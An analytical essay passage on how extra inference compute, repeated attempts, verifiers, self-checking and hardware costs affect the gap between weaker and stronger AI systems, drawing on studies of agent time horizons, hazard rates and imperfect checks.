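The gap in percentage points is small on short tasks, where both systems succeed, and on long tasks, where both fail. The compute multiple keeps growing with task length, and on long tasks it grows exponentially. So the multiple in the earlier example stays constant as the number of attempts at one task rises, but it is larger for a longer task.

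The gap also depends on how the systems divide their budget. With 1,000 steps, each can make ten runs at a 100-step task. Both then succeed about 99 per cent of the time or more, and the gap shrinks from 24 percentage points to 1. The same budget allows only two runs at a 500-step task, which widens the gap from 7.5 points to 14. This fits McFadyen and colleagues' finding that splitting a budget into ten runs helped most on questions a model could answer without tools, and usually helped older models more than newer ones.

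When a system makes independent attempts at a task, raising the chance that at least one succeeds from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 22 times as many attempts. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues report in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens needed to succeed at a given task varies much less than this in long agent runs. The success curve for each task is therefore close to a step. The agent almost never succeeds below a certain budget, and well above that budget, more tokens add little. A benchmark score can still rise smoothly with the budget, because each increase lets the agent solve another group of tasks.

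### Gaps that a larger budget closes and gaps it leaves

Whether the weaker system can eventually reach the same score therefore matters more than the gap at any one budget. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of TerminalBench, shows both outcomes. Two kinds of agent software, Codex and Terminus-2, scored differently under the usual time limit, but most of the difference disappeared when the slower one had longer, so the gap was mainly due to speed. Smaller open-weight models, including Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B, also solved many more tasks as the budget rose, but their scores levelled off lower, and no multiple of compute would let them match a stronger model's score above that level.

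In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design the physical layout of analog circuits, the weaker system used more compute and still did worse. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored an average of 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. The GPT agents made more tool calls on larger circuits, whereas several of the others already took a long time on small ones. Because each agent decided how much compute to use, these results don't show what either system would have scored with a different amount.

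*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* suggests how the two cases might fit together. Its author expects an agent's costs to rise in proportion to task length at first, much as a human's do, but expects further gains beyond some length to need ever larger amounts of compute. A more capable agent would be somewhat cheaper in the proportional range, and that range would extend to longer tasks. The weaker agent could then need a small, steady multiple of the stronger agent's compute on short tasks, and a rapidly growing multiple on tasks beyond its own range. METR (2026) likewise draws agents' scores as flattening sooner than humans' as spending rises, in a note on measures of model ability, and says this is accurate for most current tasks.

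### Experiments on long runs

Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out long tasks that require neither knowledge nor planning. Each model received a dictionary that gave five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers compared Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all answering without written reasoning.

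In each family, every model except the smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but the larger models kept the total correct for many more turns. A single-step test would have missed nearly all of this difference. Even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns.

The experiment also showed that errors were not independent. Accuracy on each turn fell as the run went on, whereas the formula H = ln(s)/ln(r) assumes that it stays constant. Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history of earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Models did worse with a long history even when every earlier answer was right, and worse still as the share of mistakes rose. The researchers call the second effect self-conditioning, which means that a model becomes more likely to make errors when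 its history contains its own earlier errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after 100 correct turns, but they still got worse when the history contained mistakes.

Self-conditioning widens a small initial difference between two systems, because the one that errs first then errs more often. But the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer, even when all the previous answers were wrong. This may be because the models' earlier reasoning was no longer in the text they read, so each turn was closer to a fresh start. Inference compute can therefore help on long tasks by leaving room for more steps and by allowing more reasoning at each step, which can make the steps more reliable.

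Another test gave the models many words at once and measured the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V3, which has 670 billion parameters, managed only about six words when it had to answer directly, while R1, the reasoning model based on it, managed over 100. Taking a majority vote among several answers increased the length only slightly, so serial compute helped much more than parallel compute in this test.

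Among the frontier models of 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent and equally likely at each step, these lengths would imply a success rate per step of about 99.99 per cent for GPT-5 and 99.95 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet. A difference of about 0.04 percentage points per step would then account for the fivefold difference in length.

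The task is artificial, and an agent allowed to run code could do it with a short program. The scoring also gives no credit for noticing and correcting a mistake. Sinha and colleagues describe success on the task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. But they also found self-conditioning on three more realistic agent benchmarks, which suggests that the effect is not limited to adding up numbers.

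### A half-life for AI agents

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea of compounding failure to METR's tests of software and research tasks. He replaced steps with the minutes a human would need and assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent is equally likely to fail in each of those minutes if it has got that far. The chance of finishing a task of length t is then

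S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T)

where T, the agent's half-life, is its 50 per cent time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance on one day's work has a 25 per cent chance on two days' work. Ord suggested that this is what one would expect if a long task is a chain of smaller ones and failing any of them ruins the whole.

Under this model, the ratio between two agents' horizons is the same at every success rate, but the difference in time shrinks as the success rate rises. An agent with a half-life of three hours always has three times the horizon of an agent with a half-life of one hour. Its horizon is two hours longer at 50 per cent success, 39 minutes longer at 80 per cent, and less than two minutes longer at 99 per cent.

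If the hazard were constant, an 80 per cent horizon would be about a third as long as a 50 per cent one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR estimated an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes and a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that 80 per cent horizons are in general four to six times shorter than 50 per cent ones. Agents therefore seem to fail on fairly short tasks more often than a constant hazard implies.

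Agents can recover from mistakes by running tests, reading error messages and trying something else. METR's paper reports, based on a reading of failed runs, that models had become much better at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating the same action. The hazard model can still account for recovery if the hazard covers only the mistakes that an agent fails to repair. If an agent makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps and repairs none of them, its 50 per cent length is 69 steps. If it repairs nine in ten, the length is about 690. Two agents that make mistakes equally often can therefore have very different horizons, which fits AISI's observation that earlier models failed to recover from errors in long runs. An agent that can repair its work can also make more use of a large budget.

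But recovery could also make the hazard change during a task. Hamilton (2026) tested this by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here λ sets the overall length scale, and κ determines whether the hazard stays constant during the task (κ = 1), falls (κ < 1) or rises (κ > 1). Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. With κ = 0.6, an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task has about a 35 per cent chance of completing a two-hour one, compared with 25 per cent under a constant hazard. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that his constant-hazard hypothesis was probably wrong.

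Hamilton also found no link between a model's size and κ. More capable models had a lower hazard throughout a task, but their hazard did not fall faster as the task went on. If two agents have the same κ, the ratio of their horizons is again the same at every success rate, so the argument for comparing horizons as ratios still holds under Hamilton's curve. There is too little data to conclude much about very high success rates. Hamilton's curve and METR's usual logistic one fit about equally well, but Ord notes that their estimates of the task length an agent can finish 99 per cent of the time differ by a factor of 20.

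Ruiqi Zhao argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that the revision went further than the evidence allows. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task but higher in some tasks than in others. The longer tasks that an agent completes tend to be those with a low hazard, so the average success rate declines more slowly than an exponential curve. The hazard seems to fall even though it doesn't fall in any task. This is the same mixing effect that Schaeffer and colleagues found with repeated attempts, and Ord mentioned it in a footnote to his original paper.

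Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as to succeed once at a comparable two-hour task. If the hazard falls during a task, the agent is less likely to succeed in both one-hour runs, because it goes through the early part, where failure is most likely, twice. Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five most capable models in the older of two data sets, the results pointed to a rising hazard.

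That last result disappeared for all ten frontier models in the newer data set when Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed with human participants. A task that takes humans twice as long may also be more than twice as hard for an agent, which would look like a rising hazard. The method assumes that the mix of difficult and easy tasks is the same at every length. Zhao concludes that researchers need to test the same task at several lengths. He says AI assistants did much of the derivation and that he checked it himself.

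*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) does something close to this, with 10,664 runs on families of tasks of adjustable length. Of three simple curves, geometric decay, the step-by-step version of a constant hazard, fit best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success stayed almost perfect up to a critical length and then collapsed. Two such models would show no difference under a budget too small to reach either one's critical length, however far apart those lengths were. The evidence on how hazards change within a task is therefore mixed. Controlled tests mostly show constant hazards or, as in Sinha and colleagues' experiment without written reasoning, rising ones.

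### AISI's horizons in hours and as a ratio

These distinctions affect how to read the 80 per cent time horizons that AISI estimated for cyber tasks at two token budgets.

| Token budget per task | One recent model | Fitted frontier | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | about 40 minutes | about 2 hours | 80 minutes | 3 |
| 50 million | about 4 hours | about 14 hours | 10 hours | 3.5 |

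The difference between the two horizons grew more than sevenfold, from 80 minutes to 10 hours, but their ratio rose by only a sixth. Most of the growth in the difference came from both horizons getting much longer. If each had grown sixfold, the difference would still have reached 8 hours, with no change in the ratio.

The difference in hours is useful for identifying jobs that only the stronger system can do. At the larger budget, an attack that takes a skilled human ten hours is within the frontier model's horizon but outside the other model's. But a growing gap in hours doesn't show that the stronger system makes better use of compute, because the gap also grows when both systems' horizons grow by the same factor.

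Even the small rise in the ratio is uncertain. One column gives figures for a single model, and the other gives figures from a trend line that AISI fitted to the best models of their time, so the ratios don't compare two particular systems at two budgets. AISI also gives round numbers. If "around 40 minutes" could mean anything from 35 to 45 and the other figures are similarly approximate, the ratio at the smaller budget could be anywhere from 2.3 to 3.9, which includes 3.5.

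AISI's stronger evidence for a widening ratio is that the frontier trend over the past year was about 60 per cent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Horizons grow exponentially along this trend, so a 60 per cent steeper slope raises the ratio between any two models on the line to the power of 1.6, and a ratio of 3 would become 5.8. That is much more than the 3.5 in the table, which suggests that the single model gained more from the larger budget than the trend would predict.

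Measured in months, that model even moved closer to the frontier. If horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated earlier, a threefold gap is a lag of about seven months. If the trend is 60 per cent steeper, horizons double every 2.9 months, and a 3.5-fold gap is a lag of about five months. These figures are only illustrative, because the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period than the comparison of slopes.

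The steeper trend is better evidence than the comparison in the table that the relative gap widens on cyber tasks, because it draws on more models. But it relies on the same long horizons at the top of the range, including the 14-hour estimate, which is longer than any task in the collection AISI used to estimate these horizons. The longest task in that collection is 12 hours. If the frontier horizon at the larger budget were also 12 hours, the ratio in the table would be 3, the same as with a twentieth of the tokens.

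## Whether answers can be checked

Extra attempts help a weaker system only if something can pick out a correct one. On MATH problems, the methods Brown and colleagues tried usually failed to do this.

A check can fail in two ways. If it rejects a right answer (a false negative), the system usually only has to try again. If it accepts a wrong one (a false positive), the search ends with an unnoticed mistake. A proof checker, which tests every step of a formal proof against the rules of logic, never accepts an invalid proof. Unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, miss any bug those inputs don't trigger. A language model acting as a judge can accept a bad argument because it reads well.

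### The limit on trying again

Suppose a system answers correctly with probability p, and a check accepts a share c of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

p·c/(p·c + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose a system gets 20 per cent of its attempts right, and a check accepts every right answer and 10 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, the check will accept all 20 right answers and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, so 20 of the 28 accepted answers, or 71 per cent, will be right. Someone who allows up to ten attempts and takes the first accepted answer will be right 69 per cent of the time, and allowing more attempts can't raise that above 71 per cent.

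*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) uses this limit to argue that a weak model can't always catch up with a strong one. If the strong model's accuracy on one attempt is higher than the share of correct answers among those of the weak model's that pass the check, the weak model can't match it by resampling, even with unlimited compute. In the example, the weak model could not match a model that is right 75 per cent of the time on its first attempt.

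The outcome depends heavily on how good the check is. The table compares a system with 20 per cent accuracy and one with 60 per cent when both can resample until an answer passes. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) uses a similar range of checks on programming problems, from no filter to a full set of tests, with artificial filters in between that reject 25, 50 or 75 per cent of wrong programs.

| Wrong answers rejected | Weaker system | Stronger system | Gap (points) |
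|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 60% | 40 |
| 50% | 33% | 75% | 42 |
| 75% | 50% | 86% | 36 |
| 90% | 71% | 94% | 22 |
| 99% | 96% | 99% | 3 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0 |

With a check that rejects 90 per cent of wrong answers, the weaker system scores 71 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for a single unchecked attempt by the stronger system. The weaker system falls behind again if the stronger one can also use the check.

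If a check accepts right answers with probability c and wrong answers with probability f, the odds that an accepted answer is right are the original odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by c/f. When c and f are the same for both systems, the check adds the same amount to each system's log-odds. As in the logistic model, the gap in percentage points can then widen or narrow while the gap in log-odds stays the same. The limit disappears only if the check never accepts a wrong answer (f = 0).

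The argument assumes that the user stops at the first answer that passes. They could instead collect many passing answers and choose the most common one. In the example, 71 per cent of the passing answers are right, so if the right answers agree, this would nearly always give the right answer. Voting could make things worse on a harder task, where most passing answers may share the same mistake.

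### Programs that pass the tests and are still wrong

Stroebl and colleagues measured the limit on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, contain many more hidden tests. They used the original tests as the imperfect check and the extended ones to find out which programs were really correct. Each model wrote at least 200 programs for every HumanEval task and 50 for every MBPP task. The models included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Code Llama and Cohere's Command models.

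Models that more often wrote a correct program on their first attempt also had a larger share of correct programs among those that passed the tests. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts would still have scored below a single attempt by GPT-4o. The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90 per cent of the passing programs were correct. One task, for example, was to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program that also turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

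Extra attempts can also do harm. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In it, 58 per cent of tasks are easy, with an 87 per cent chance of success per attempt, and the rest are hard, with a 13 per cent chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The first attempt produces a correct program on 56 per cent of tasks and a wrong one that passes on 11 per cent. The third attempt adds correct programs on only 2.8 per cent of tasks and wrong ones that pass on 3.9 per cent, because most of the remaining tasks are hard. With unlimited attempts, 72 per cent of tasks end with a correct program and 28 per cent with a hidden bug.

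If a hidden bug does as much harm as a correct program does good, the user should therefore stop after two attempts, even if compute is free. In the experiments, when a bug did four times as much harm as a correct program did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models tested. When it did ten times as much, the researchers' model implies that nearly all the systems should make no attempts. The best number varies a good deal between models. Wrong programs accumulated much more slowly for Code Llama and Command than for Llama 3.1 70B, so more attempts were worthwhile when bugs did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

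The experiments use human-written tests, which few programmers have for new software. Tests written by a model might also reject correct programs, and a weaker model might write worse tests. Stroebl and colleagues left open whether this happens, but if it does, weaker systems could do worse in practice than they did in these experiments.

### Weaker models make more obvious mistakes

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found a more favourable result for weaker systems. They used 14 open-weight models, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o to write and judge answers. The 12 benchmarks supplied 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 questions that require reasoning about a text or a scientific problem. Each judge wrote out its reasoning and then marked the answer correct or incorrect, without seeing the official solution.

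To measure the benefit, the researchers took 64 answers from a model to each problem and calculated the share that were right, first among all the answers and then among those the judge accepted. If the judge accepted none, they used the model's original score. The share of accepted answers that are right is also what limits resampling in Stroebl and colleagues' argument. With GPT-4o as the judge, the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B, two open-weight models from Google, fell from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5.

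That comparison covers 181 mathematics problems that the 15 models solved 70 to 80 per cent of the time on average, so it shows weaker models catching up on fairly easy problems. Across all the problems in a subject, the judge usually closed 30 to 50 per cent of the gap between a weaker and a stronger model. It raised the scores of weak and mid-level models most, and had much less effect on the strongest models and on the hardest problems.

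This is partly because weaker models' mistakes are easier to see. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 per cent of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves, made arithmetic mistakes or failed to give a final answer.

One problem asked for the probability that two numbers, each chosen at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then added in the case where the sum is odd and concluded that the probability was 100 per cent. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the judge, spotted the contradiction and worked out the right answer, 13/18. GPT-4o overlooked the possibility that both numbers are 2, but its reasoning was otherwise consistent and it answered 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted that answer, although it had solved the same problem correctly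 when checking Llama-3.1-8B's work.

### How both results can hold

If a weaker system's mistakes are easier to detect, checking helps it catch up, but this may not be enough to make up for its lower accuracy. Suppose the weaker system is right 20 per cent of the time and the stronger one 70 per cent. A check accepts every right answer, along with 10 per cent of the weaker system's wrong answers and 40 per cent of the stronger system's. Of the accepted answers, 71 per cent of the weaker system's are right, compared with 85 per cent of the stronger system's.

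If a check accepts both systems' right answers equally often, the weaker system catches up only when the check accepts the stronger system's wrong answers more often than the weaker system's, by a factor at least as large as the ratio between the two systems' odds of being right. In Zhou and colleagues' mathematics results, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32 per cent of one Gemma model's wrong answers and 83 per cent of the other's, a ratio of 2.6. That ratio would let a system that is right 50 per cent of the time catch up with one that is right 72 per cent of the time, but not with one that is right 90 per cent of the time. The two Gemma models were only 10 percentage points apart on problems that most models could solve, so there was a smaller gap to close.

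Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produce more false positives. They measured the share of passing programs that were wrong, which rises when a model seldom writes correct programs, even if the tests catch its mistakes as often as they catch a stronger model's. The finding is enough to establish the limit on resampling, but it doesn't show that weaker models' mistakes are harder to catch or support the researchers' suggestion that weaker models understand the tasks less well.

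The checks also differ. GPT-4o read the whole solution, including any signs of confusion that make a weak model's reasoning easy to reject. Unit tests don't detect those signs because they examine only what a program does on certain inputs.

### Borrowing a stronger judge

When GPT-4o judges answers from a 9-billion-parameter model, some of the resulting capability comes from GPT-4o. The same problem applies to Liu and colleagues' 0.5B model, which used a much larger reward model. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the judge's contribution by pairing different sizes of Llama 2 and Qwen2 models. The improvement grew with the judge's training compute when the model writing the answers stayed the same. It shrank as the model writing the answers got stronger when the judge stayed the same, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding.

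A judge can still be a cheaper way to use a strong model. On the same 181 problems, Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o as a judge with GPT-4o answering by itself:

| Model that answers | Judge | Correct | GPT-4o tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 93.8% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | None | 95.2% | 482 |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-4o | 95.4% | 193 |

A small model with GPT-4o checking its answers matched GPT-4o working alone, using 40 per cent as many tokens. But the small model was already right nearly 94 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o's checking added only 1.6 points. The token figures appear to cover one answer per problem. If the small model were right less often, GPT-4o would have to check several answers to find a good one, and three checks would use more tokens than solving the problem directly.

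A strong model used as a judge often struggles with the same hard problems as the model it is judging. Zhou and colleagues found that judges tend to work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are judging. When GPT-4o wrongly rejected correct answers to hard problems, its explanation contained a mistake in its own working in 39 per cent of cases. On the hardest problems, replacing GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B made little difference, because neither judge helped much.

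A stronger model used as a judge therefore helps a weaker system mainly on problems that the judge can solve, and someone with full access to the judge could often ask it for the answer directly. A proof checker, by contrast, can confirm a proof that no available model could have found, and it works equally well for everyone. Frontier developers have no stronger model to use as a judge, so their systems have to check their own work on tasks that lack a tool like a proof checker.

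### Models that check their own answers

Song and colleagues asked whether this ability improves with scale. They defined the generation-verification gap as a model's accuracy on the answers it accepts minus its accuracy on all its answers. They also calculated a relative gap, dividing the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible. A rise from 90 to 95 per cent and a rise from 50 to 75 per cent are both relative gains of one half.

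The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had not been given the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question in GSM8K and MATH and judged each answer once. For some judging methods, such as writing an explanation and then a score from 1 to 10, the relative gain rose steadily with training compute. Song and colleagues suspect it rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. The absolute gain showed no such trend.

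In one comparison of Qwen2 models, keeping only the answers that passed three kinds of self-check raised accuracy by 3.1 percentage points for the 0.5B model, 7.6 for the 1.5B, 5.5 for the 7B and 3.7 for the 72B. The 72B model gained fewer points than the 1.5B and 7B models partly because it had fewer mistakes to remove. Qwen2-0.5B and Llama 2 7B gained nothing from nearly all the methods tested, even though Qwen2-0.5B solved some of the problems.

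Self-checking widened the gap on small Sudoku puzzles. Qwen2-7B solved 2.1 per cent of them and Qwen2-72B solved 8.8 per cent. After each model filtered its own answers, the 7B model still solved about 2 per cent, while the 72B model solved nearly 26 per cent. Only the largest models could check solutions reliably, though a short program can do it easily. With such a program, the smaller model could have kept trying until it found a solution. The same puzzles can therefore favour the stronger system or let the weaker one catch up, depending on what checks the answers.

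Self-checking barely helped any model on factual questions. Accuracy ranged from 14 per cent for Qwen2-1.5B to 41 per cent for Qwen2-72B, and filtering changed it by less than one point in either direction. A model that hasn't learned a fact has no way to identify the right answer, even when it produces it. Longer thinking also helped little with world knowledge in the GIM results.

These models predate most reasoning models, and each answer was limited to 512 tokens. Zhou and colleagues also tried two reasoning models as judges, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode. Longer reasoning helped these judges detect mistakes on easier problems, but they still had more trouble with mistakes from stronger models, which remains the main obstacle to checking those models' answers.

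### Combining several weak checks

A developer who has no strong check can combine several weak ones. Suppose two checks each accept all right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 per cent of wrong answers pass both. For a system with 20 per cent accuracy, adding the second check raises the share of accepted answers that are right from 71 to 96 per cent. If both checks accept the same wrong answers, the share stays at 71 per cent.

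When judges vary in quality, it is hard to decide how much weight to give each one. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) notes that in a simple majority vote, bad judges can cancel out good ones. Weaver, the method in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), estimates the weights from a small set of answers known to be right or wrong and from how the judges vote on the others. On one set of college-level questions, the curves fitted to an 8B model's results level off at about 84 per cent with Weaver and 72 per cent with a majority vote among the answers. Coverage levels off at 99 per cent, so even Weaver leaves many correct answers unused. These limits are extrapolations, and another fit has majority voting level off at an implausible 100 per cent on a harder set of questions.

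Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, estimate the weights without any known answers. Their method builds on the idea that if judges make mistakes independently, they agree more often than chance only because each of them tracks the truth. Score an acceptance as +1 and a rejection as −1. The covariance between two judges, i and j, which measures how far their verdicts move together, is then

(1 − b²)·(2πᵢ − 1)·(2πⱼ − 1)

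where π is a judge's balanced accuracy, the average of how often it accepts right answers and how often it rejects wrong ones, and b is the share of answers that are right minus the share that are wrong. Three judges give three such equations, which is enough to work out which judges are better without knowing a single right answer, provided that most of them do better than chance.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes, so they are not independent judges. An older method that assumes independence did worse than a simple average of the judges' scores in 7 of 10 tests. FUSE chooses a cut-off for each judge's scores that makes the verdicts closer to independent. It usually matched or beat Weaver, and it clearly beat simple averages and majority votes in every setting except a set of International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist problems.

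This makes checking cheaper for developers who can't pay experts to label answers. But the method needs most of its judges to do better than chance on each question, which they are most likely to fail to do on hard problems. On some hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, Zhou and colleagues' judges did worse than chance because they kept reaching wrong answers and rejecting the right ones. Combining many such judges would make a wrong verdict more likely. Weaker systems therefore gain most from combined checks on problems of medium difficulty.

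### Checking one step at a time

A system can also use a check after every step, which in theory helps weak systems a lot. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) prove that a model with only a small chance of producing a correct next step can produce reliable long solutions if a verifier filters each step. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. Without checks, it completes the solution correctly about once in a million attempts. With a perfect check after each step, it needs an average of two tries per step, or 40 in total.

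But false positives accumulate over the 20 steps. If the check accepts 10 per cent of wrong steps, about 91 per cent of the accepted steps are right, and all 20 are right only 15 per cent of the time. If it accepts 1 per cent of wrong steps, all 20 are right 82 per cent of the time. Balcan and colleagues likewise find that the rate of wrong solutions depends on how often the verifier accepts a wrong step, while rejecting a correct step mostly adds extra tries.

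The verifier has to learn from an expert who marks the first mistake in each solution, or from a set of correct solutions to each problem, so part of the capability again comes from whoever provides the marks or solutions. A weak model with such a verifier could do long tasks that it would almost never finish alone. But for many of the tasks given to agents, nobody has yet built a step-by-step check that is accurate enough.

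### Where reliable checks exist

Stroebl and colleagues surveyed 20 papers that use verifiers. Eight used a verifier with no false positives, which in every case was a proof checker for mathematics. The other 12 used imperfect checks, such as unit tests and model judges, for tasks that included programming, question answering and travel planning.

Some practical tasks also come with an exact check. In the cyber tasks AISI uses, a captured flag shows that the attack worked. A weaker system can keep trying such tasks until its budget runs out, although against a real target, failed attempts might alert the defenders. Software can be tested too, but the tests may be thorough or superficial. Medical advice and most research questions have no quick, exact test, so a system needs either a judge or an expert. Some questions have a definite answer that the system can't test for itself, which may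 be why AISI's feedback on whether an answer was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam.

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies how to combine an automatic score with a more laborious check, such as inspection by a person. If the score accurately estimates the chance that an answer is right, the best policy is to reject answers below one threshold, accept those above another and inspect only those in between. The score also has to separate right answers from wrong ones. A score that gives every answer the average chance of being right is accurate overall but doesn't help decide which to inspect. In experiments on mathematics and puzzles, this approach was nearly as reliable as inspecting every answer and needed far fewer inspections.

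Weaker systems still need more inspection for each correct result. Suppose an expert inspects every answer that passes an automatic check with a 10 per cent false-positive rate. The expert would inspect about 1.1 answers for each correct one from a system with 60 per cent accuracy, 1.4 at 20 per cent accuracy, and 11 at 1 per cent. When an expert's time costs more than the compute, the extra inspection can cancel the savings from using a cheaper model.

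## Equal tokens, equal hardware and equal money

A token budget leaves out several things, including inspection. Two systems that use "the same extra compute" may write the same number of tokens, do the same amount of arithmetic, occupy the same hardware for the same time, or cost the same amount of money. The choice of measure can change which system does better.

Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, compare a 4-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter model that writes 8,000 tokens. The table shows how many tokens the smaller model can write for "the same compute". The last row assumes that the smaller model's tokens sell for a quarter of the price of the larger model's.

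| Both models use the same | Tokens for the 4B model |
|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 8,000 |
| Arithmetic | about 24,000 |
| Hardware time | about 9,000 |
| Money | 32,000 |

At equal arithmetic, the 4B model looks like the better choice, because it can finish most tasks with its 24,000 tokens, while the 14B model's 8,000 are usually too few to solve complex ones. But at equal hardware time, the 4B model gets barely more tokens than the 14B model, and its advantage disappears.

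### Why long answers cost so much

The difference comes from memory. To produce each new token, a model has to read the stored results for all the earlier ones, known as the KV cache. Sadhukhan and colleagues add the time this takes to the usual count of arithmetic. For one answer of L tokens to a short question, their cost is roughly

cost ≈ 2·P·L + r·D·L² + I·D·L²

where P is the number of parameters and D is the size of the cache per token. The first term is the arithmetic that uses the parameters. The second is the arithmetic of attention, with r depending on the model's design. The third is the cost of reading the cache, where I is the number of operations the chip could do in the time it takes to fetch one unit of data. Chips calculate much faster than they fetch data, so I is large and the third term soon outgrows the others.

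A server also has to fetch the parameters, but it can do that once for many users' requests. Each conversation has its own cache, so the server has to fetch each cache separately.

The work attention takes grows with the square of an answer's length, because an answer twice as long has twice as many tokens, and each token requires reading about twice as much earlier text on average. Sadhukhan and colleagues calculate that beyond about 4,000 tokens, attention takes 10 to 1,000 times as much work as the arithmetic with the parameters. In Press's calculation, attention added only a tenth at 8,000 tokens, but that was for a very large model and counted only arithmetic.

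Small models save less than their size suggests because their caches are not much smaller than those of large models. Qwen3-0.6B needs a 3.5 GB cache for 32,000 tokens, nearly three times the 1.2 GB the model itself takes up. Qwen3-32B has over 50 times as many parameters but needs only 8 GB for the same text. For an answer of that length, reading the cache accounts for nearly all the resources used, so the 32B model uses little more than twice as much per token as the 0.6B model.

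The same relationship explains the 9,000 tokens in the table. In the Qwen3 family, doubling the parameters makes the cache only about 1.18 times as large. Going from 4 billion to 14 billion parameters is about 1.8 doublings, so the cache becomes about 1.35 times as large. If cost is proportional to D·L², the smaller model can write √1.35 ≈ 1.16 times as many tokens, or about 9,300.

By the same formula, ten answers of 3,000 tokens need only about a tenth as much cache reading as one answer of 30,000 tokens, though the total token count is the same. A comparison at equal tokens therefore understates the hardware use of long runs, which tend to help stronger systems most. Agent software that replaces old text with a summary reduces this effect by limiting the cache's growth.

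### When a larger model is the better use of hardware

Sadhukhan and colleagues applied their cost model to Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, mainly on the AIME24 mathematics problems. They varied either the length of the reasoning or the number of attempts and calculated the cost on Nvidia's B200 chip.

Below 14 billion parameters, moving to a larger model raised accuracy more than using the same resources for longer reasoning or more attempts. From 14 billion upwards, more reasoning helped more than a larger model. The 14B model beat the 4B and 8B models even at budgets where accuracy was below 40 per cent, and the 0.6B model was the best choice only at budgets where hardly any model solved anything. The threshold was 7 billion in another family, the Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. Moving to a model of the threshold size before adding more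 reasoning cut the resources needed for a given accuracy by up to a factor of three.

This weakens the case for giving small models many attempts. When the researchers counted only arithmetic, they too found that repeated sampling from small models reached high coverage with the least compute. When they also counted memory, a 14B model with fewer attempts needed less. The correction matters less for Wu and colleagues' results, because their solutions averaged about 280 tokens, too short for attention to add much. It matters most for reasoning models, which may write tens of thousands of tokens.

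The thresholds don't apply to every test. On AIME24, the 32B model was only 3 percentage points more accurate than the 14B model, so moving up to the larger model gained little. The threshold might be higher on a test where the 32B model had a larger lead. The comparison of repeated attempts also assumes a perfect check.

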